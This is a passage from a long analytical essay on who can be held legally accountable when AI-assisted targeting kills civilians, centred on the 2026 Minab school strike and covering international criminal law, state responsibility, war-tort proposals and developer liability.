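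Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the teams that work to prevent civilian harm by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people. Centcom's team went from ten people to one, and none of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and the officials could not say whether one would have exposed the error. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, told the AP that everyone there knew the no-strike lists were out of date, and that the office had been updating them until Hegseth shrank it.

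Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". According to the Post, a three-star officer usually makes that decision for planned targets, after legal advisers have reviewed the file. The Post could not establish who approved the school as a target. Officials who say that humans were at fault, or that humans always decide, have so far not named the person responsible.

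### Nine months without a report

Some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible for the school strike, the officials told the Los Angeles Times. Within a week, Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters that military investigators thought U.S. responsibility was likely. Later in March, Hegseth announced that Centcom had appointed a general from outside the command to lead a formal investigation, and promised to share the truth "when we have it", according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026).

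Appearing before the House of Representatives in May, Cooper linked the explosion to an American attack. But shortly before the AP published its reconstruction in July, President Donald Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States was responsible. On 14 July he told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened.

News reports from that month disagree on how far the investigation had got. Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, relayed a CNN report that the final phase had not begun (*Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike*, 2026). The officials who spoke in September said the inquiry had been nearly complete for several months. These accounts may refer to different things. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, also based on CNN, distinguishes a delayed review of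 the intelligence from the investigation that began in March, in which investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, an outside body, was the first to reach a conclusion. On 17 September it reported reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by carrying out an indiscriminate attack that killed civilians. It concluded that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at, so the strike was not a stray shot at the base. It did not find that anyone knew the building was a school and attacked it for that reason. The mission says, in a passage quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, that the United States acted "with the requisite mental element of recklessness", because it was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and went ahead. Whether that would be enough to convict a particular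 person is a separate question, and the mission did not have access to the Pentagon's file.

The mission's findings are not binding. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the White House called the Human Rights Council, which appointed the mission, a source of "unserious nonsense". The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. Neither offered a different account of what happened at the school.

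In October, senior Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report on the Iran school strike until after the congressional elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. More than 70 Democratic lawmakers had written to Hegseth to demand answers. The House defence bill contained a clause requiring the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. But the Pentagon was still calling the investigation "ongoing", and under such a clause it can postpone the deadline by not declaring the report complete.

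On 27 November, after the elections, ABC Color reported that the Pentagon had still not released its findings and that the US government had not acknowledged carrying out the attack. That week, a court in Tehran held the first hearing of a civil case in which relatives of the dead are seeking compensation from the United States. The published accounts do not mention the American military disciplining anyone.

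The families cannot count on their own government to be candid either. The AP found that Iranian authorities made parents take part in a state funeral, and that some feared retribution if they spoke to journalists. Amnesty International, which also holds the United States responsible, accused the authorities of exploiting the deaths for propaganda. Zarei, whose son Alí died, spoke to EFE in the ruins. He first asked for an explanation of how and why people with the best technology, radars and satellites had attacked the school. He also wants Trump to apologise and stand trial.

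### Drones in Ukraine

At Minab and in Gaza, people approved the attacks. Drones in Ukraine raise the question of whether anybody chose the target at all.

Both sides there jam the radio links that pilots use to steer drones. Many drones therefore carry software that locks on to an object the pilot has picked and guides the drone over the last few hundred metres. The pilot has chosen the target and can answer for that choice much as a gunner does, although he may be unable to call off the attack if a civilian walks into view. But in June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets by itself.

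A reportedly autonomous attack near Bakhmut and a July 2026 drone attack that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia show how hard it is to determine who should answer for such attacks. An investigator has to know what mode the drone was in, what kinds of object its software was set to detect and where its crew had told it to search. The wreckage may contain a processor powerful enough to run image-recognition software, but that proves only that the drone *could* have chosen a target. The settings and video may have burned, or may exist only on the launching unit's computer, which the side that collects the wreckage usually doesn't have.

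Investigators have had more success with drones that people steer. In May 2025 a UN commission concluded that Russian drone crews had committed murder as a crime against humanity in Kherson province, where they had hunted civilians for months. Its evidence included drone video that Russian channels had posted online, which showed the crews following people before dropping explosives on them. If software had selected the same people, a commander could claim that it had mistaken them for soldiers. That claim might be impossible to disprove in a single case, but it would not be credible after a hundred such cases in the same streets.

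### Where responsibility became hard to trace

Most of the people whose mistakes led to the deaths on Flight 655, in Kunduz and in Kabul were on a ship, in an aircraft or at a command post at the time, so investigators could find them and ask what they had seen. The error at Minab was at least seven years old and had passed through several organisations before a missile was assigned to the target. In Gaza, if Abraham's sources are right, the most important choices were general ones about scores and error rates, which the file on a particular strike might not record. In Ukraine, investigators may be unable to reconstruct the last few minutes of a drone attack.

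Only the last of these difficulties depends on AI. On 7 May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, because the CIA had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. The CIA's maps were out of date, the databases of protected sites listed the embassy at its old address, and the strike went ahead despite an intelligence officer's doubts about the target. The case closely resembles Minab, but Maven did not yet exist. American officials gave China a detailed explanation within six weeks. Eleven months after the bombing, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others.

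An error can still be traced when it involves an old database and several agencies. Maven probably made the error at Minab more dangerous by moving a bad entry through the process faster and by giving some staff the impression that something had checked it. But investigators have interviewed people involved in the strike, and officials can list the opportunities they missed. The lack of public accountability for Minab therefore has a mostly political cause. The Pentagon seems to know a good deal about how the school became a target, but it has not told the parents.

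## Can a commander or operator be convicted when the machine was wrong?

Even if the Pentagon published its report and named the officer who approved the school in Minab as a target, a prosecutor seeking a war crime conviction would still have to prove what the officer knew and intended that day. No published evidence suggests that the officer knew it was a school.

Bo (2025) points out in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that nobody had yet been prosecuted for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon system (AWS) or any other AI targeting system. Any view of how a trial would end is therefore partly a guess.

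### What a prosecutor has to prove

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects, and a separate clause covers hospitals. It is also a crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the military advantage.

The *act* is easy to prove in the clinic case, because the commander ordered a crew to bomb that building and the crew did so. With an autonomous weapon, lawyers can dispute even this. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagines an armed sea drone that patrols a set area, attacks whatever it identifies as an enemy warship, and sinks a cruise ship. The officer who switched the drone on had never heard of the cruise ship, so it is unclear whether he directed an attack against it. Bo cites similar doubts from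 the lawyer Paola Gaeta about whether an attack caused by a system's failure counts as the act of its user.

The *mental element* is usually the bigger obstacle. Article 30 of the Statute requires intent and knowledge unless another rule sets a different standard. People intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". They know of a circumstance if they are aware it exists. The commander meant to destroy the building, but he thought it was a command post, so he did not mean to attack a clinic.

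A commander or operator who suspected the machine was wrong but acted anyway may have been reckless, meaning that he saw a serious risk and took it. ICC judges have disagreed about whether recklessness is enough for a conviction. In 2007 a pre-trial chamber accepted a form of it in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga. Later chambers have read the words "will occur" in the court's statute as requiring something close to certainty, which rules recklessness out.

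Additional Protocol I is worded differently. It requires states to prosecute an attack on civilians as a grave breach if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. The ICRC's 1987 commentary interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted that reading in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo.

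So a commander who signed the file thinking "this might be a clinic" could be convicted by a court that follows the Galić judgment but acquitted at the ICC. The UN mission's finding that the United States acted recklessly at Minab might likewise support a conviction under the Protocol's standard, but would probably not be enough under Article 30.

### Honest mistakes

Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility only if it negates the mental element. For a crime that requires intent, an honest mistake usually does. *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) frames the issue as whether relying on faulty AI output was a *reasonable* mistake, but Article 32 does not require the mistake to be reasonable. An unreasonable belief still excludes intent if the officer sincerely held it, although judges may not believe that he did. Some national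 laws are stricter. American military law, for example, requires the mistake to be both honest and reasonable for many offences.

A German case shows that an honest mistake can protect an officer from prosecution. In September 2009 Colonel Georg Klein called in an American air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked near Kunduz. An informant had assured the Germans that everyone around the tankers was an insurgent. The pilots suggested flying low over the crowd first as a warning, and Klein declined. The bombs killed dozens of people, many of them civilians. Federal prosecutors closed the case the following year because Klein had believed that no civilians were there. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights held that Germany had investigated properly.

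If Klein had been misled by a score of 0.94 instead of by an informant, the result would probably have been the same. In 2016, the American military reasoned similarly about the strike on the Kunduz hospital. General Joseph Votel, then head of Centcom, said the strike was not a war crime because the crew had not hit a hospital intentionally.

Convicting someone may be easier when the software was right. Scharf and Bazzy describe an Israeli strike in late 2023 on Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. An experimental AI tool had estimated his location from intercepted calls. Officers approved the strike despite internal warnings that it would destroy several apartment buildings, and it killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. Nobody who received those warnings could plead a mistake about the buildings. The dispute in court would be whether they knew that the deaths would be clearly excessive,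 and the software would have little bearing on that question.

### A duty to check

The mistake defence seems to reward officers who don't check too closely. One remedy would be to punish the failure to check, since attackers already have a duty to verify their targets. But breaching that duty is not in itself a war crime.

Marta Bo, a researcher in international criminal law, makes this point in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). She adds that a gross failure to verify can still be *evidence* of intent, knowledge or recklessness. In her view, the failure at Minab was so apparent, and its result so foreseeable, that it would be hard to deny that the strike's planners either intended an unlawful attack or consciously accepted the risk of one.

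This seems right as a point about evidence, but too confident about Minab. A reviewer could have seen the painted walls and football pitch, but if he never opened a recent picture, they don't show what he suspected. Bo wrote less than a month after the strike. If some staff expected Maven to flag stale intelligence, as officials said in September, their lawyers could argue that they honestly thought the check had happened. The case would be much stronger against someone who knew this database was full of old entries and approved a target from it without looking at a photograph.

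Bo also thinks software can make more precautions feasible. According to her, users of such platforms can choose which datasets the recommendations draw on and can have the system flag old data. Not doing so would itself breach the duty to take precautions.

In *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI*, Leah West (2024), a Canadian law professor who served ten years in the army, tries to spell out what a commander has to know. She starts from the phrase "appropriate care" in a non-binding, US-drafted declaration on military AI. She reads it as requiring commanders and operators to make a conscious decision for the particular situation, based on how the system works, their training, the target and its surroundings, and the law. Before relying on a recommendation, a commander should know how well the system distinguishes civilians from combatants, how often its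 data is updated, how it weighs new information against old, and whether it is set to hold back when a target is ambiguous.

West holds a commander liable if he fails any one of three tests "and a war crime ensues". He must have reasonably understood how the weapon operates, authorised it for its intended use and within the law, and met his duties as a commander when it malfunctioned or a subordinate misused it.

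Most of the difficulty is in that last condition. A commander who never asked how the software worked was careless, but that does not make a mistaken strike a war crime. West's questions work better as a standard for discipline or for ordinary military offences. American military law punishes dereliction of duty even when it is only negligent, and treats killing through culpable negligence as manslaughter, so a prosecutor who could not prove a war crime might still be able to prove one of these offences.

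### Why software is not a subordinate

*Command responsibility* allows a court to convict a superior who neither ordered a crime nor took part in it. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the prosecutor has to prove that:

1. The accused had effective control over certain forces.
2. Those forces committed a crime that the court can try.
3. The crime resulted from the accused's failure to control them properly.
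4. The accused knew, or should have known, that they were committing the crime or about to commit it.
5. The accused failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it, or to report it to the authorities.

People who worry about AI like the doctrine of command responsibility because its "should have known" standard comes close to punishing negligence. (The customary rule requires that the commander "had reason to know", which courts have taken to mean that he had information that should have alerted him.) But the lower standard applies only to crimes that someone else committed. Software has no intentions, so it commits no crime when it ranks a clinic as a command post. If the analyst also made an honest mistake, no subordinate has committed a crime for which the commander could answer.

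The other elements of command responsibility fit no better. Akkuş (2023), in *Command Accountability for AI Weapon Systems in the Law of Armed Conflict*, observes that the Rome Statute presupposes that both commanders and subordinates are human. A commander can switch a program off or return it to its maker, but cannot put it on trial. The doctrine still works when a person misuses a machine. If a drone operator deliberately sends an autonomous weapon to attack a clinic, and the commander ignores reports that the operator has done so before, the commander is as liable as if the operator had used a rifle.

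Commanders are hard to convict even when their subordinates are human. In 2016 the ICC convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former vice-president of Congo, over crimes his militia committed in the Central African Republic. Appeal judges acquitted him two years later, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered how little he could do from another country.

Scharf and Bazzy nevertheless want courts to treat AI systems as "digital subordinates". Under their proposal, a commander's duty to train his troops would become a duty to have the system properly designed, tested and updated, and his duty to supervise them would become a duty to monitor the system and stop it when necessary. The duty to discipline would apply to the people behind the software. Developers, procurement officials and operators would also count as commanders, since each controls part of what the system does.

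This list of duties is sensible, but there is still no underlying crime, because Scharf and Bazzy themselves accept that AI has no intent. The list also stretches the idea of control, because the developer in the clinic case could not have stopped the strike and had no authority over anyone in the headquarters. Article 22 of the Rome Statute prohibits judges from extending the definition of a crime by analogy. Lawyers can argue about whether this covers ways of *taking part* in crimes, but a defence lawyer would certainly cite it.

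Scharf and Bazzy's other proposal relies on accessory liability, with the software as a "digital co-perpetrator". They base it on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who had helped supply weapons for a massacre in the village of Bogoro. The judges convicted him for knowingly contributing to the crimes of a group, without finding that he carried out the killings himself. Scharf and Bazzy reason that people who knowingly contribute to a dangerous targeting system could be accessories in the same way.

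But Katanga's group intended to attack civilians, and he knew it. The court used Article 25(3)(d), which requires a group with a common criminal purpose. A headquarters that relies on bad software while trying to hit command posts has no such purpose. The precedent could apply to a developer who kept supplying an army he knew was killing civilians deliberately, but not to one who was only careless.

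Scharf and Bazzy reject *strict liability*, which would remove the mental element altogether. Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake have argued for it using a doctrine from the Yugoslavia tribunal, under which members of a joint criminal plan are liable for further crimes that were a foreseeable result of the plan. Scharf and Bazzy reply that the doctrine still requires foreseeability, and that the Khmer Rouge tribunal refused to apply it. Real strict liability would need a new treaty, and they fear that reopening the existing treaties would weaken them. That is a good reason not to expect a new treaty soon, and judges cannot impose strict liability without one.

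### The clinic strike in three versions

Imagine that the commander *knew the error rate*. Tests had shown that 5% of the buildings on the list were civilian, and he approved 200 of them without any independent check. Alternatively, he *ignored a warning* from the analyst, who had written in the file that ambulances kept stopping at the building. Or he *had no reason to doubt*, because the tests had gone well and he had looked carefully at photographs that showed nothing unusual. The likely results for a charge of attacking a civilian object are:

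| | Knew the error rate | Ignored a warning | Had no reason to doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander | Acquittal at the ICC; conviction possible where recklessness is enough | Conviction if he believed the warning; disputed if he was unsure | No crime |
| Legal adviser | Acquittal | Conviction possible if the adviser read the warning and cleared the strike | No crime |
| Analyst | Acquittal | Acquittal | No crime |
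| Aircrew | Acquittal | Acquittal, unless they knew of the warning | No crime |
| Procurement official | Acquittal | Acquittal | No crime |
| Developer | Acquittal | Acquittal | No crime |

The *commander who knew the error rate* raises the hardest legal question. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 200 buildings were military is less than 1 in 28,000, so he was almost certain to bomb some civilian buildings. That sounds like awareness that civilian buildings would be hit in the ordinary course of events. But he had a 95% chance of being right about each building, including the clinic. Lawyers could argue for judging the whole list together or each strike separately. The ICC would probably judge each strike, because the crime is directing an attack at a particular object.

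The Yugoslavia tribunal twice had to decide what to infer from the use of inaccurate weapons. It convicted Milan Martić, a Croatian Serb leader, for firing rockets at Zagreb in 1995 from so far away that they could not hit a specific target in the city. From this and other evidence, the judges concluded that he was attacking civilians. In the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina, the trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of an unlawful attack. The appeal judges found no basis for the 200-metre threshold and acquitted him in 2012.

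If half of an army's list was wrong, judges might infer that it was attacking civilians, as they did in Martić's case, but an error rate of 5% is probably too low to support that inference. Nobody has settled how high the rate must be. Bo asks whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make a weapon indiscriminate in itself, and finds no agreement.

The *commander who ignored a warning* is the most likely of these people to go to prison. If he believed the analyst, he knew the building was a clinic, and he can't defend himself by citing the software's score. If he was unsure, the verdict depends on how the court resolves the disagreement about recklessness. Under the Protocol, attackers who are in doubt must also presume that a building normally used by civilians is not serving a military purpose, so he had a legal reason to hold fire. But if he testifies convincingly that he dismissed the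 warning because the software had been right 19 times in a row, his automation bias would help to acquit him.

Whether the legal adviser could be convicted of aiding a crime may depend on the court. The ICC requires that the person aided the crime for the purpose of facilitating it, whereas the Yugoslavia tribunal required only knowledge. An adviser who read about the ambulances and cleared the strike anyway would therefore be harder to convict at the ICC. The analyst reported what she saw, but if she had deliberately left out the ambulances to get a clinic bombed, she would be the main culprit and the commander would be her unwitting instrument.

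The developer and the procurement official are too far removed from the strike to be charged with war crimes, even if they did their jobs badly. If the developer hid the test results, a national prosecutor might bring a charge of fraud or negligence. Human Rights Watch concluded in 2015 that operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers would probably escape liability for what fully autonomous weapons do, because of legal obstacles.

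When the *commander had no reason to doubt* the machine, lawyers mostly agree that there is no crime. West holds that neither a malfunction, such as an unforeseeable hardware failure, nor an unforeseeable software error makes anyone criminally liable if no person was at fault. She thinks such cases are rare, and that fears of an accountability gap are overblown because the state can still be held responsible.

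### Does the gap have to be larger than the human one?

Kevin Jon Heller, a law professor in Copenhagen who has advised the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, is not troubled by most of these acquittals. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), he argues that they are nothing new. Nobody commits a crime when a normally reliable cruise missile malfunctions and kills civilians, or when a soldier fires at a vehicle that he honestly mistakes for a tank. In a passage that Bo quotes, Heller writes that an accountability gap matters only if it is "larger than the ones that currently exist when states use only human soldiers". He expects machines to misidentify fewer targets than soldiers do, which would make the gap smaller.

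"Larger" could refer here to the number of wrongful acts for which nobody can be convicted, or to their share of all wrongful acts. Suppose an army of human soldiers wrongly destroys 100 civilian buildings a year, and courts could convict someone in 5 of those cases. Machines then reduce the total to 50, but nobody is guilty in any of them. The number of buildings destroyed with no culprit has fallen from 95 to 50, while the share has risen from 95% to 100%. People who mainly want fewer deaths will look at the number, but those who think the fear of prison keeps officers careful should worry about the share, because no officer in this example has reason to fear prison.

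Bo rejects the comparison. She agrees that the human gap exists but denies that it is inevitable. She says it persists partly because the law mainly targets intended harm, and partly because governments lack the will to pursue unintended harm and assume that some mistakes are bound to happen. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else, much as the people at the headquarters could. If this process is the benchmark, an army can add software to it and claim that nothing has got worse, because no one was being held responsible before.

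She also doubts that anyone can count human and machine errors separately, because people shape the software and the software shapes what officers see. Some of the officers' mistakes are "forced errors", which earlier faults in the system made inevitable. There are also few reliable statistics on how often people choose the wrong target.

In his reply, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) insists that the comparison is empirical. He points to psychological experiments and data on soldiers' shooting accuracy, and puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon. Where people and machines work together, he would ask whether the software helps people identify targets more accurately, and would not object if it does.

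That is a good answer to the claim that nobody can compare the two, but it is about civilian deaths, and he does not return to the question of who could be convicted. A system that makes fewer mistakes may also leave fewer people who can be held responsible for them, so Bo's point that the existing gap is a poor benchmark still holds. Heller is right, though, that AI did not create the gap, since Colonel Klein went free because of an informant.

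Bo expects that as people do less of the attacking and more of the supervising, courts will increasingly have to judge failures to supervise. She also expects the mental element of the crime to shift from direct intent towards knowledge and risk. Judges would then ask what dangers the user or developer could foresee and understand, and a commander who knew the system's error rate could be convicted.

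Punishing foreseeable risk could also convict the wrong person. Bo notes that after aviation accidents, blame stayed with the pilots even as automated systems took over more of the flying. An officer who has 90 seconds per file can foresee that he will miss something. If courts don't ask who set that pace, he will be the easiest person to convict.

### Getting a case to court

A prosecutor would also need evidence, most of which is secret. Bo writes that classification and limited access to operational information are obstacles even in cases without AI. At the ICC, a government can resist handing over material if it says disclosure would harm its national security, and a state that never joined the court generally has no duty to cooperate.

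Software can also make it harder to trace a mistake to its source. Scharf and Bazzy warn that a system may have changed since the strike, so that experts can't reconstruct how it worked at the time. The law professor Laurie Blank, cited by Responsible Statecraft, describes a "temporal accountability collapse", in which the original mistake happened during training, years before it led to any deaths. Bo thinks that with some kinds of AI it may be impossible to prove what caused an attack.

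This matters most if the accused is a developer. To convict the commander, a prosecutor has to prove what he believed, but doesn't have to explain why the software gave the clinic 0.94. The best evidence of the commander's belief would be the test reports he received, the analyst's note and a log of what he opened before he signed. An army can keep such records even if nobody understands the software, and Bo suggests that better logging would help investigators.

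Finally, some court must have jurisdiction. The ICC can try crimes committed on a member state's territory or by its nationals. It claims jurisdiction over Gaza because Palestine joined in 2015, and over Ukraine because Ukraine accepted its authority and later joined. It has issued arrest warrants for Israeli and Russian leaders, but neither Israel nor Russia is a member, and the court does not hold trials without the accused present.

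Neither the United States nor Iran belongs to the court. Iran could accept its jurisdiction over Minab by a declaration, but this would expose Iranian officials to prosecution as well. The UN Security Council could refer the case, but the United States has a veto. Courts in other countries can sometimes try foreigners for war crimes, but usually only if the suspect is in the country. An American court is therefore best placed to try an American officer for Minab, but the government that would have to bring the charges is withholding the report.

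## Can the state or the company answer instead?

The families in Minab can have a claim against the United States even if no officer is convicted. They, or the Iranian government on their behalf, would have to prove that American forces carried out the strike and that it broke international law. They generally would not have to prove what any particular officer knew or intended.

### Why the state needs no guilty officer

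Lawyers usually start from a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under Article 4, anything a state's organs do, including its armed forces, counts as an act of that state. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that it therefore doesn't matter who or what carried out the attack. If an army launches an autonomous weapon that picks the wrong target, that attack counts as the state's own. Malik and colleagues warn against relying instead on Article 8, which concerns private groups acting for a state. Under the test that the International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied to such groups in 1986, a state can finance and equip rebels, and even select their targets, without answering for their crimes.

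Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a state at war responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and liable to pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". The United States and Iran signed the Protocol but never ratified it. However, a 1907 Hague convention that the United States did ratify contains almost the same rule, which lawyers generally regard as binding on every state.

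State responsibility also avoids the problem of many hands. At the headquarters, the analyst, the adviser, the commander and the procurement official could each blame somebody else, but all four worked for the same state. At Minab, the American state's responsibility does not depend on whether the Defense Intelligence Agency or Centcom should have corrected the old database entry, though that question matters a great deal to an individual officer.

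The claimants still have to prove a breach, and the duty to verify a target requires only what is feasible. The ICC would probably acquit the commander who knew the error rate and checked nothing, but his state would almost certainly have broken its duty to verify. If he had no reason to doubt the software, the state probably owes the families nothing, though lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake still breaches the rule against attacking civilian objects. In both cases, the state that did the bombing holds most of the evidence of what was feasible.

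### Why victims seldom get a remedy

Even families with a good claim will struggle to find a court that can hear it. International claims usually belong to governments, so the Minab families depend on Iran to bring theirs. The ICJ can take a case only if both states have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it. Iran sued over Flight 655 partly under a 1955 friendship treaty, and that case led to the $61.8 million settlement. The United States announced in 2018 that it was ending the treaty.

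Cases that do go ahead can take decades. The Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Uganda in 1999 for invading it. The court found Uganda responsible in 2005 and set the compensation at $325 million in 2022. Uganda owed that money to the Congolese government, not directly to the people the Ugandan army had harmed.

Courts normally have to dismiss a suit against a foreign state over what its armed forces did in war. Italian courts let victims of Nazi Germany sue Germany, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice held that this violated Germany's immunity. The relatives who are suing the United States in Tehran may win, but they will find it hard to collect because few courts outside Iran would enforce the judgment.

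Victims can't expect much from the courts of the state that bombed them, either. American law allows people to sue the government for negligence, but excludes claims over wartime combat and claims for injuries suffered abroad. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2016 that relatives of the people killed at the Kunduz tankers had no claim under German state-liability law, because that law did not cover military operations abroad.

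Most victims therefore get only what the attacker chooses to give them. Germany paid the families of the tanker victims $5,000 each, and the United States paid $6,000 for each person killed in the Kunduz hospital. Neither government accepted that it owed the money.

### War torts

The law professor Rebecca Crootof would fill this gap with an international version of *tort law*, under which an injured person can claim money from whoever caused the injury. In *War Torts* (2016), she argues that autonomous weapons are too useful for states to give up but will inevitably cause disasters that nobody intended. Courts faced a similar problem during the Industrial Revolution, when machines injured large numbers of strangers, and modern tort law developed in response. Crootof proposes that states be liable for serious violations of humanitarian law caused by their autonomous weapons. This would be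 *strict liability*, so victims would not have to prove that anyone had been careless.

Her 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, goes further. Under current law, nobody owes anything for lawful, unintended harm, however many civilians die. She would make states pay for this harm as well, whether or not AI was involved.

| Route | What triggers it | Who bears it | Would it cover the clinic if everyone took care? |
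|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal trial | A crime with the required mental element | The convicted person | No |
| State responsibility | Breach of international law | The state | Probably not |
| *War Torts* (2016) | Serious violation by an autonomous weapon | The state | No, because a person approved the strike |
| *War Torts* (2022) | Harm to civilians, lawful or not | The state | Yes |

Under the 2022 scheme, the state would owe payment even for a strike it was entitled to carry out, so the payment is not a punishment. Similarly, a city that demolishes a house to stop a fire might owe the owner a new one.

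Such payments could still make states more careful, depending on the amount. The Flight 655 settlement came to about $250,000 for each of the 248 Iranians killed. At that rate, the 156 deaths that EFE listed at Minab would cost about $39 million. At the rate for the Kunduz hospital, they would cost less than $1 million, while a single cruise missile can cost about $2 million. Only the higher rate would give a defence ministry much financial reason to check old database entries, and only if it paid from its own budget.

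But the states that would pay the most would have to agree to do so. In a footnote, Crootof quotes the lawyer Noah Sachs on a discouraging precedent. Governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage, but few have entered into force.

### Whether money is enough

Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that punishment gives victims the satisfaction of seeing a guilty party condemned and helps them avoid blaming a whole people. A state payment does neither, and the taxpayers who fund it had even less say over the clinic than the analyst did.

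Under the Commission's articles, a state may owe not only money but also *satisfaction*, which can mean acknowledging the breach or formally apologising. Zarei, whose son died at Minab, asked for an explanation, an apology and a trial. A state could explain and apologise without finding anyone guilty, but it could give him a trial only if some person had committed a crime.

Payment would not close what Danaher calls the retribution gap, but that is a weak reason not to pay when nobody deserves punishment. A trial would then only create a scapegoat, and the families would still have lost their breadwinner. The objection is much stronger when someone does deserve punishment and the state pays to avoid finding out who.

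### Telling the legislature

A state that explains itself only after a disaster can choose what to reveal. To inform legislators earlier, Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify a parliamentary committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber operation that could affect civilian infrastructure. The government would have to confirm that it had identified who deployed and commanded the system and had assessed proportionality. It would also have to describe the targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee could question the reviewers in closed session and publish a redacted summary. Malik and colleagues expect false testimony to be harder to keep up than a false report, but concede that they know of no direct test of this.

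They compared oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. Laws that give a committee access to secrets often exclude operations still under way. Britain's committee can examine a particular operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation has ended, so the prime minister can block scrutiny of the government. Australia's law bars its committee from examining particular operations at all.

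The United States may be an exception, but only for intelligence operations. Congress must be told within 48 hours about military operations to kill or capture specific people, but gets only one briefing a quarter on military cyber operations. Malik and colleagues prefer the Canadian approach, in which a minister can postpone a review that would be harmful but must give reasons and allow it once the operation ends.

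The paper's three historical cases are weak evidence for a rule about AI. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and the destructive NotPetya program both spread through conventional code. The paper calls the third, a Chinese intrusion into American infrastructure known as Volt Typhoon, the most AI-intensive, but the intruders are known mainly for using the networks' own tools. The cases do support the narrower point that no legislature reviewed the operations beforehand.

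The proposal would need changes to work for air strikes. A committee could not usefully read 200 notices a day, but it could read one notice about the software that included its error rate and the time officers would have for each file. Legislators who learned that 5% of the listed buildings were civilian, and that each file would get 90 seconds, could have objected before anyone bombed the clinic. They might not have objected, since the patients were not their voters, and notification would not have given them a veto.

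A government could also avoid the duty by never making the internal finding that triggers it, much as the Pentagon can delay reporting on Minab by not declaring its investigation complete. Malik and colleagues would therefore have the authorisation trigger the duty, because the operation cannot go ahead without it.

### What a developer could be liable for

The families of the clinic's patients might also sue the company that made the ranking software. In an ordinary product liability case, they would have to prove that the product was defective when the company sold it and that the defect caused the deaths. An error rate of 5% is not necessarily a defect, especially if the company disclosed it. The families would do better to argue that the company never tested the software on hospitals, or that it knew about the problem with patients' phones and gave no warning. The company would reply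 that the army chose to bomb without checking.

Relatives of people killed on Flight 655 sued the United States and the companies that had built the *Vincennes*' Aegis system. A federal appeals court rejected the case in 1992, holding that neither the government nor the manufacturers owe a duty of care to people at whom the armed forces direct their fire in authorised combat.

Military suppliers have another defence in American law. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in the case of a Marine helicopter co-pilot who drowned when he could not get out after a crash. It held that a contractor is not liable for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. This defence fits learning software badly because officials can specify an accuracy score but can hardly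 approve in detail how a model will rank a building it has never processed.

*Complicity* would require the developer to have known that its customer was committing crimes, not just to have sold a bad product. In 1946 a British military court sentenced Bruno Tesch to death because his firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz and he knew that the SS was killing people with it. A Dutch court convicted the trader Frans van Anraat in 2005 for selling Saddam Hussein's government the raw material for mustard gas. Both men knew about their customers' crimes, whereas the developer of the ranking software thought the army was bombing command posts.

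Secrecy makes any such case harder to bring. American officials can ask a court to exclude evidence as a state secret. In 2010, such a request ended a suit against Jeppesen, a Boeing subsidiary accused of helping to arrange the CIA's secret prisoner flights, before any court had decided whether the accusation was true.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Suppliers may know little about how the armed forces use their products. Anthropic's contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude, the company's language model, for intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but barred its use for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the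 model.
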